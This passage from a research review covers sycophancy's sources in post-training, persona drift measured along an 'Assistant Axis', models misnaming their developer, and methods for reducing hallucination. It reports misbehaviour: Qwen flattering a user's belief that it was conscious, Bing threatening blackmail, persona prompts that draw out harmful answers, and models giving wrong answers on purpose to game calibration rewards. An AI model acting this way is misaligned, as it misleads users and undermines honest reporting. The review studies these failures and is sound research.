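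Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each final model's internal activity as it processed sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the opinion questions, and took the average difference between the two as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how strongly each training example activated that direction. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

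This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Two of the highest-scoring datasets consist of math problems that contain no flattery, only invented people such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool. The direction may partly respond to named characters and cheerful language, which Yang and colleagues also noticed in the high-scoring examples. Strengthening the direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic in open-ended replies but had almost no effect on OLMo 3.

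Fine-tuning data may also carry the effects of earlier preference training, because much of it comes from more advanced models that developers had already trained on human preferences. If such a model writes flattering answers, a new model fine-tuned on those answers can learn flattery before its own preference training begins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their results therefore show more clearly when these three models became sycophantic than whether human preferences were the original cause.

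### Why the studies disagree about base models

The two studies appear to contradict each other about base models. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected. In Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, the base model had the highest sycophancy score in all three model families. Both studies tested the Llama-3.1 8B base model, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation.

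The two tests differ mainly in how the user objects. Yao and colleagues' bare objection only expressed doubt, whereas every rebuttal in Yang and colleagues' test named a wrong answer. Many also claimed expertise, gave a made-up argument, or cited a nonexistent paper and included an abstract for it. When the user in Yao and colleagues' test named an alternative, Llama-3.1's base model adopted it about half the time, much closer to the 59% in Yang and colleagues' test.

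Half of the rebuttals also came before the question, in a new prompt that opened with a note giving the wrong answer. Under Yao and colleagues' definitions, this measures deference to a claim in the prompt, which they also found in base models. In the other half, the prompt for base models ended with the words "Revised Answer:". Those words make a different answer a likely continuation, regardless of what the model has learned about pleasing users.

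Yao and colleagues scored sycophancy from the probabilities of answer letters, while Yang and colleagues had each model write a full reply and used another model to judge it. The second method is closer to ordinary use, but it counts any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophancy, even if the model ignored the user's suggestion and made a new mistake. Base models are probably more prone to such mistakes when solving a math problem again. Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when the user simply asks again, so their results cannot separate these mistakes from sycophancy.

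The overall rebuttal scores also combine two subjects that changed in different ways:

| Correct answers lost after a rebuttal | Base | Fine-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math, SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 25.2% |
| School math, OLMo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 60.6% |
| School math, Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| Medicine, SmolLM3 | 66.1% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| Medicine, OLMo 3 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 81.6% |
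| Medicine, Tülu 3 | 61.2% | 79.6% | 71.9% |

Fine-tuning made the models less likely to give in on math questions, where they can check an answer by reworking it. In medicine, where they depend more on recall, OLMo 3 changed little, but SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became much more likely to give in. Their overall scores hide this increase partly because math made up a larger share of their correct first answers after fine-tuning. With the base model's mix of subjects, Tülu 3's fine-tuned score would be about 62%, slightly above the base model's 59%.

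The medical results therefore fit Yao and colleagues' conclusion better than the overall scores do. Both studies also found that preference training made Tülu 3 give in to pushback less often, while OLMo became more likely to give in at each stage after fine-tuning. However, one study tested OLMo-2 and the other OLMo 3.

### Conditioning on the prompt and learned compliance

These tests partly measure ordinary conditioning on earlier text. In training text, a sentence that names an answer is often followed by the same answer, so a model fitted to that text should raise the answer's probability, whoever suggested it. This part of sycophancy fits the claim that the problem comes from learning a distribution. Researchers could not remove it completely without also making the model ignore useful information. Retrieval, for example, depends on the same conditioning.

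Post-training can still change the strength of this influence. It increased the weight of a user's opinion in three lineages but barely changed it in the Llama-3.1 lineage. A model could also learn to distinguish good evidence from bad. In Yang and colleagues' test, the Llama-3.1 base model gave up correct medical answers after about 61% of false rebuttals and corrected wrong ones after about 61% of true rebuttals. The final Tülu 3 model was more compliant and somewhat better at telling the two apart, giving in to 72% of the false rebuttals and accepting 85% of the true ones.

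It is harder to explain as ordinary conditioning why a model gives up a firmly held answer when a user says "I don't think that's right", since most of the base models tested this way kept their answers. The same applies to much of the comforting and evasive advice in the social benchmark, which increased sharply with fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an internal direction associated with sycophancy early in OLMo 3's pretraining, so later training may draw on something the base model already represents. But whether the model gives in to an objection that offers no reasons depends heavily on later training.

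Neither kind of behavior requires random sampling. Yao and colleagues read the model's probabilities directly, and Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding in the rebuttal test, so the models changed correct answers without any random choice of tokens.

No result showed that post-training must produce compliance. Yao and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model would keep a high-confidence answer when a user objects without support, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when its confidence was low. Each property appeared in at least one of their checkpoints, but no checkpoint had all three.

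## Identity instability in conversations and inside the network

A user's objection can change a model's answer, and a conversation can also change the character the model answers as. Pretraining text comes from many authors, including doctors, novelists, internet trolls and the writers of films about rogue computers. A model trained on that text can write like any of them. On this view, the helpful assistant is one character among many, and it is stable only to the extent that training has made it more probable than the others.

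Identity instability takes at least three forms. A model may commit to different things each time someone samples a reply to the same text. It may drift away from its starting character within one conversation. It may also describe itself falsely, for instance by naming the wrong developer.

### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. Its input opens with hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a character would. The user's messages are added to that text and can extend or override the description. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told users that it loved them and threatened some with blackmail. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and hostile computers are stock figures in fiction, so a conversation that resembles such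 a story makes those characters more likely to appear.

They add that a model, unlike an actor who has studied one part, has a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each new message changes that distribution. In an invented example, a model gives 70% to a patient tutor and 30% to a sarcastic forum poster, and the user sends a message that is four times as likely in a conversation with the poster. The odds change from 70:30 to 70:120, so the tutor's share falls to 37%. If training had started the tutor at 99.9%, one such message would leave it at 99.6%, but five in a row would lower it to 49%.

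The account concerns base models, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Both accounts are hard to refute from transcripts alone, because a model that leaves one character is still playing some other part. Testing them requires a way to measure which character a model is playing.

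### Twenty questions without a chosen object

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the distribution over characters with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. This could not happen if it had settled on one object at the start.

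Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a version of the game for physics students and used it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the model said its object was man-made, he resampled its answer to whether the object was relatively small and got "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. A game that continued from "yes" ended with a lamp, and one that continued from "no" ended with a car. Answers to less ambiguous questions, such as whether the object was man-made, were more stable.

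Random sampling determines which object the model names, but it isn't why the model hadn't chosen one beforehand. Greedy decoding would name the same object at every regeneration, but only because it repeats the same calculation. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to missing storage. Suppose the host of a hangman game has revealed "_ a _ e", and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if the word is "lake" and no if it is "game". A model given only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities and can't be right in both.

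They tested this by copying a conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was this or that candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the conversation. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. They also had models play a patient with an undisclosed illness, as a medical student might for practice. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that passed, with and without a short private note that the model rewrote at each turn:

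| Task and setup | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public text only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, with private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, public text only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, with private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The temperature was 0.3 throughout, so the note improved consistency without a change in sampling. Four existing memory systems did little better than public text alone on hangman, since they store what the conversation has already revealed. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness it was supposed to keep secret, which counted as a failure. Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated this remedy, saying in a footnote that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily overcome the problem.

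Baldelli and colleagues' proof assumes that the host's secret could be either of two words, although their theorem is worded as if no model without private storage could keep any fixed secret. A model that used "lake" in every game would pass, because its parameters would supply the word each time. Training can store a character in the parameters in the same way, since developers usually want the same character in every conversation, and the operator's instructions are part of the text. The game therefore shows that a model can leave a detail unsettled when neither its parameters nor the text determines it. For example, a chatbot might name a different favorite novel in each sample and still be reliably polite.

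Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, claims more broadly that models without persistent state cannot remain the same interlocutor over time, however large they become. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In one example, a model's saved notes record that the user has favism, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous. The model recommends aspirin, the user reminds it of the condition, and it recommends another unsuitable drug. Natangelo regards saved notes as retrieval rather than true memory. But the model had access to both the note and the reminder, so its second mistake is a failure to use information, which more storage alone would not fix.

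### Finding the Assistant inside the network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a model's current character in its activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 275 roles, from "consultant" and "gamer" to "ghost" and "hive", with five sets of instructions for each. Under each set, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The model also gave 1,200 answers as its ordinary self.

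A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role. For each remaining role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers into one list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these lists differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and other fantastical figures at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range away from one end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles that the models played fully.

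To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers added multiples of it to the models' activations as they generated text, a technique called steering. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, Alibaba, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

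Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis before post-training. When they ran Gemma's base model on the role-play answers, the main directions were almost identical to those in the post-trained version. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them, though the post-trained model had written the text. Steering gives more direct evidence. They took the axis from post-trained models, applied it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the base models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant thus seems to draw on helpful human characters learned in pretraining, with post-training adding further traits, such as being an AI.

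### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues next tracked each model's position on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the user, with 100 conversations per pairing in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing. With all three simulated users, they moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

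The model was farthest from the assistant end after users pressed it to reflect on its own processes, demanded an account of its inner experience, asked it to write in a particular voice or disclosed emotional distress. It stayed near that end when they asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. The drift appears in averages over many conversations and in the same areas each time, so unlucky random token choices cannot explain it.

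The content of the latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to respond largely to the current message, rather than to evidence for another character that builds up message by message, and conversations seem to drift partly because their messages become more extreme. Ordinary messages can also reverse the drift. In one conversation, instructions to play a broker of inside information moved Qwen far from the assistant end, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

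Moving away from the assistant end did not always lead to harm, since the angel and demon personas are about equally far from it. But replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. A model's position after one turn also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered harmful questions on the next. In one simulated conversation, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". Lu and colleagues describe this as sycophantic reinforcement, so in this case drift and sycophancy are part of the same failure.

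Drift also occurs outside emotional conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found that two copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted from their assigned characters within eight rounds of conversation. Lu and colleagues report that Li's group blamed a decline in the attention the model pays to its original instructions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long automated coding sessions, whereas coding conversations stayed stable in Lu and colleagues' study. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues' conversations had at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps and measured the tone and stated identity of the replies. Across 23 models from 10 organizations, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. All of these models generate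 text from a learned distribution, so differences this large suggest that drift depends on how developers train a model.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. At chosen layers, the program replaces the activations h with:

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the program adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. The cap therefore affects only replies that have moved too far from the assistant. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which is close to the default assistant's average. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

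They measured the effect on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the harmful questions alone. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly.

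These figures may be a little too favorable, since Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same tests. Each prompt is also an outright request for a new character, so the tests don't measure gradual drift. The evidence on drift comes from a handful of conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with the cap in place. The capped Qwen was more cautious with the user who believed it was conscious, and it encouraged an isolated user to seek contact with other people. A full test would count harmful replies across many drifting conversations, preferably with human users. The three models were also well behind the most capable ones and did not use reasoning.

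The cap is an internal repair, but a simpler measure may also work. *ContextEcho* reports that a one-time intervention it calls an anchor largely restored the intended manner in all the models it tested, while summarizing the earlier conversation did not do so reliably.

### Directions for single traits

The method behind the axis comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. They instructed a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. This gave them directions, which they called "persona vectors", for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. Developers can use such directions to detect unwanted changes during fine-tuning, or steer along them to strengthen or weaken a trait.

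Finding a direction for hallucination in a model's activations suggests that inventing facts is partly a style of answering, which the model can adopt more or less strongly. The statistical explanation is still needed, because steering cannot give the model facts it lacks.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when such directions form by searching 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining for directions for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not all at once, and humor had barely emerged by the end. The directions may have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text.

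Directions from these early checkpoints also steered the finished chatbot. When the researchers added the early sycophancy direction to its activations, it became more sycophantic, even though the directions kept changing during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the traits and post-training adjusts their strength. The evidence that pretraining creates them is good, and a second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. But steering shows only that the network can express a trait when its activations are altered, so a direction's early appearance doesn't establish how the chatbot behaves by default.

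Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering had less effect on sycophancy after preference optimization, while Yang and colleagues found that the same stage slightly raised OLMo 3's scores on sycophancy benchmarks. These results are compatible because steering experiments measure how much sycophancy steering adds, while benchmarks measure how sycophantic the model is without steering.

### Models that name the wrong developer

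A model can describe itself falsely in its first reply, without any drift. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. In public examples they collected, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's model Wenxin, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3.

Pretraining makes such errors likely. Text written before a model's release contains little or nothing about that model, but it may mention its predecessors and competitors thousands of times. A model fitted to this text will give the well-known names a high probability unless post-training teaches it the right one. Pretraining also makes false claims to be human likely, since people wrote most of the text in which someone says "I". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a case in which Claude told employees it would deliver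 snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

Another possible cause is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can pass on the stronger model's name, just as it can pass on flattery. Li and colleagues found that the outputs of models that misidentified themselves differed clearly from those of the models they named, and concluded that the errors were hallucinations rather than signs of copying. Their comparison is good evidence against a renamed copy but weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's answers can still write quite differently.

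Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked 16 more recent models indirect questions about their identity, with up to three follow-ups if a model avoided answering. They ran 90 or 120 conversations with each model, all at a temperature of 1. The share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from near zero for GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to cause mistakes and models generally identify themselves correctly when asked directly. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation is the cause but did not test for it.

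All 16 models sampled at the same temperature, so random sampling can't explain why their rates differ so much. The rates also fell between successive versions, from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had better identity training, but have no direct evidence of this. Such training would be a comparatively easy fix, because a developer always knows the correct answer and can add as many training examples of it as necessary.

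## Trials of repair: abstention, retrieval and training against agreement

Training a model to abstain is harder than training it to give its own name, because the questions it should decline depend on what it has learned. Such training can work only if the model's internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

### Signals that an answer is missing

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit makes the model decline to answer by default. When a name is familiar, "known entity" features (patterns of internal activity) suppress the refusal and the model answers. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that builds on this work, describes how Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in a small Google model and confirmed their role by intervening on them. Steering with such features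 can make a chat model invent facts about an unknown name or refuse a question about a well-known one.

Familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact. If newspapers mention a person a thousand times but never give their birthday, the name may switch off the refusal, and the model may produce a date anyway. Anthropic's researchers suspected that many hallucinations arise when refusals are wrongly suppressed in this way. The forum post also reports that Gemma, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the familiarity features still worked on this wrong answer.

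Tracing a circuit explains how a refusal arises, but not how often the signal behind it is right. Researchers can measure that with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether an answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared a probe with other sources of confidence. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing some of the passages needed for the answers. In the table, ranking is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.50 is chance level. The other tasks are six datasets the model did not train on.

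| Source of the confidence score | Ranking, HotpotQA | Ranking, other tasks | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model writes down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the last layer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

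The probe's low calibration error on HotpotQA does not by itself show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. The model answered 63% of those questions correctly, so a probe that gave every answer a confidence of 63% would also have almost no calibration error. The token probabilities ranked answers best but were far too high. Damani and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the model committing to an answer while it reasons. A probe of an earlier layer, or of the model before it starts reasoning, might do better.

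Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning between samples. A program samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Ten samples that give ten different birthdays have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine samples give 4 May, in various wordings, and one gives 2 November, the entropy is about 0.33. A high value suggests the model is inventing its answers, and software can then replace them with an abstention.

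The method misses errors that a model repeats. When Huang and colleagues resampled the most confident errors of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the models usually repeated them, but such errors were a small minority of the models' mistakes.

The two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested is a simple method related to semantic entropy. Calculations from their published scores show that it removed about two-thirds of the false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded between 8% and 27% of the correct answers. The model had marked every remaining false answer as consistent with its other attempt.

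### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

These signals are imperfect but better than nothing, yet models often answer without a good basis. Kalai and colleagues blame this on benchmarks that score an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and finds only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's ten-point scale may still favor guessing, because an "I don't know" doesn't help the user much and might receive a 3 or 4, while the instructions allow a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

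Two OpenAI models differed far more in their error rates than in their accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher despite its many more errors. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining to guess.

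An old remedy from exams is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. For a guess at X's birthday that has a 40% chance of being right, the scores are:

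| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 |

The right threshold depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so the model can adjust to it.

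### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four models, with and without a stated rubric, and measured whether the consistency check raised or lowered each score. Each cell shows the score without the check, then with it:

| Model | Rubric not stated, errors cost 0 | Rubric not stated, errors cost 1 | Rubric stated, errors cost 0 | Rubric stated, errors cost 1 |
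|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score in the first column, which measures plain accuracy, but raises every model's score in the second, which grades the same responses with a penalty for errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced false answers from 28% to 9% of questions and correct answers from 71% to 61%. That trade is worthwhile whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough.

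When the rubric is stated, the check helps in both columns, but for different reasons. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition Kalai and colleagues used a different prompt, which had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains there come from choosing between answers rather than abstaining.

Stating the rubric also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

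Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Their experiment also leaves the models' training unchanged. It shows that a different scoring method would favor a known remedy, but researchers would have to train a model with a different reward to test whether it becomes more reliable.

### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-way reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and false answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran no trial of this kind before concluding that only external checks can eliminate hallucination.

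The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one abstention and one false answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer scores higher than the abstention, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer.

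They trained on one benchmark, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three others. These are the averages when the models had to answer from memory:

| Model and reward | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
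| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The comparison between the two rewards is good evidence for the post-training claim because the data and method are otherwise the same. The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention and increased false answers. Changing the value of an abstention from −1 to 0 reduced Llama's false answers by 43 points and its correct answers by 6. For Qwen, the reductions were 58 and 10 points.

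After training, about 60% of the answers Llama still gave were correct, up from 38% before. The 60% figure is consistent with a threshold of 0.5. On MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, only 34% were correct, so the model was still answering many questions it should have declined.

Developers can move along this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. With retrieval on CRAG, raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered Llama's false answers from 19.4% to 15.8% but also lowered its correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The threshold rule predicts both decreases, since the higher reward raises the break-even confidence for answering from 50% to 75%.

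The learned behavior also carried over to arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and false answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. A supervised method did much worse, which labels a question "I don't know" if 256 sampled answers are all wrong and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. After this training on CRAG, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the math problems, most of which it could have solved. Reinforcement learning may avoid this because it scores the model's current answers, while the supervised labels are fixed in advance.

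### Following a stated threshold

TruthRL builds in a single confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a quiz player want different ones. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to follow any threshold t stated in the prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, but the model's behavior did not follow the stated threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every preference about risk.

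He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation. GRPO divides each response's score by the standard deviation of its group. Take a group in which half the responses abstain and half are false:

| Threshold | Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
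| 0.9 | 0 and −9 | +4.5 and −4.5 | +1 and −1 |

The last column is the same in both rows, so the ninefold penalty has no effect on training. The penalty's size matters only in groups that contain correct answers, false answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues removed the division. To keep very large penalties from destabilizing training, they also gradually shrank all rewards at high thresholds. This leaves the best policy unchanged because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

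Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the resulting Qwen3-4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, its average accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 47.1% for a model trained only to be correct. On competition math, the first answers it withheld as the threshold rose were mostly wrong.

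The method worked worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 for ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters did hardly better. The training data consisted of math problems and HotpotQA questions with supplied passages, so the model had little practice at judging its own memory. The earlier SimpleQA results suggest that not all models share this weakness. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and o4-mini on 21%, although GPT-5-mini had no clear advantage when both had to guess.

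### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model writes down:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions of rain. Suppose the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. Stating 40% confidence scores 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 on average, while stating 90% scores about −0.09. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating that probability honestly scores p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing its most likely answer.

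On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. Before either kind of training, the base model's error was 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the other datasets. These errors are for confidence percentages that the model writes after reasoning, so they are consistent with the finding that base models' token probabilities are well calibrated on short answers.

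The reward does not make the model withhold any answers, so a user who ignores the stated confidence receives as many falsehoods as before. Kalai and colleagues add that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Small changes to the formula can also break it. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an honest 40% guess earns about −0.27 on average, while a wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by being wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of exploitation in Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models. Under some confidence rewards, accuracy fell as abstention rose, because the scoring counted abstentions as wrong answers and the models used them to collect the calibration reward. More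 frequent abstention is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless researchers also check which answers the abstentions replaced.

### Retrieval and its remaining errors

Unlike abstention, retrieval can supply a missing fact. In Wei and colleagues' tests, adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised Llama's average accuracy from 32.1% to 37.7% without further training. False answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because abstentions fell from 14.8% to 8.2%. The documents apparently led the model to answer some questions that they did not settle. Qwen benefited more, as its false answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%.

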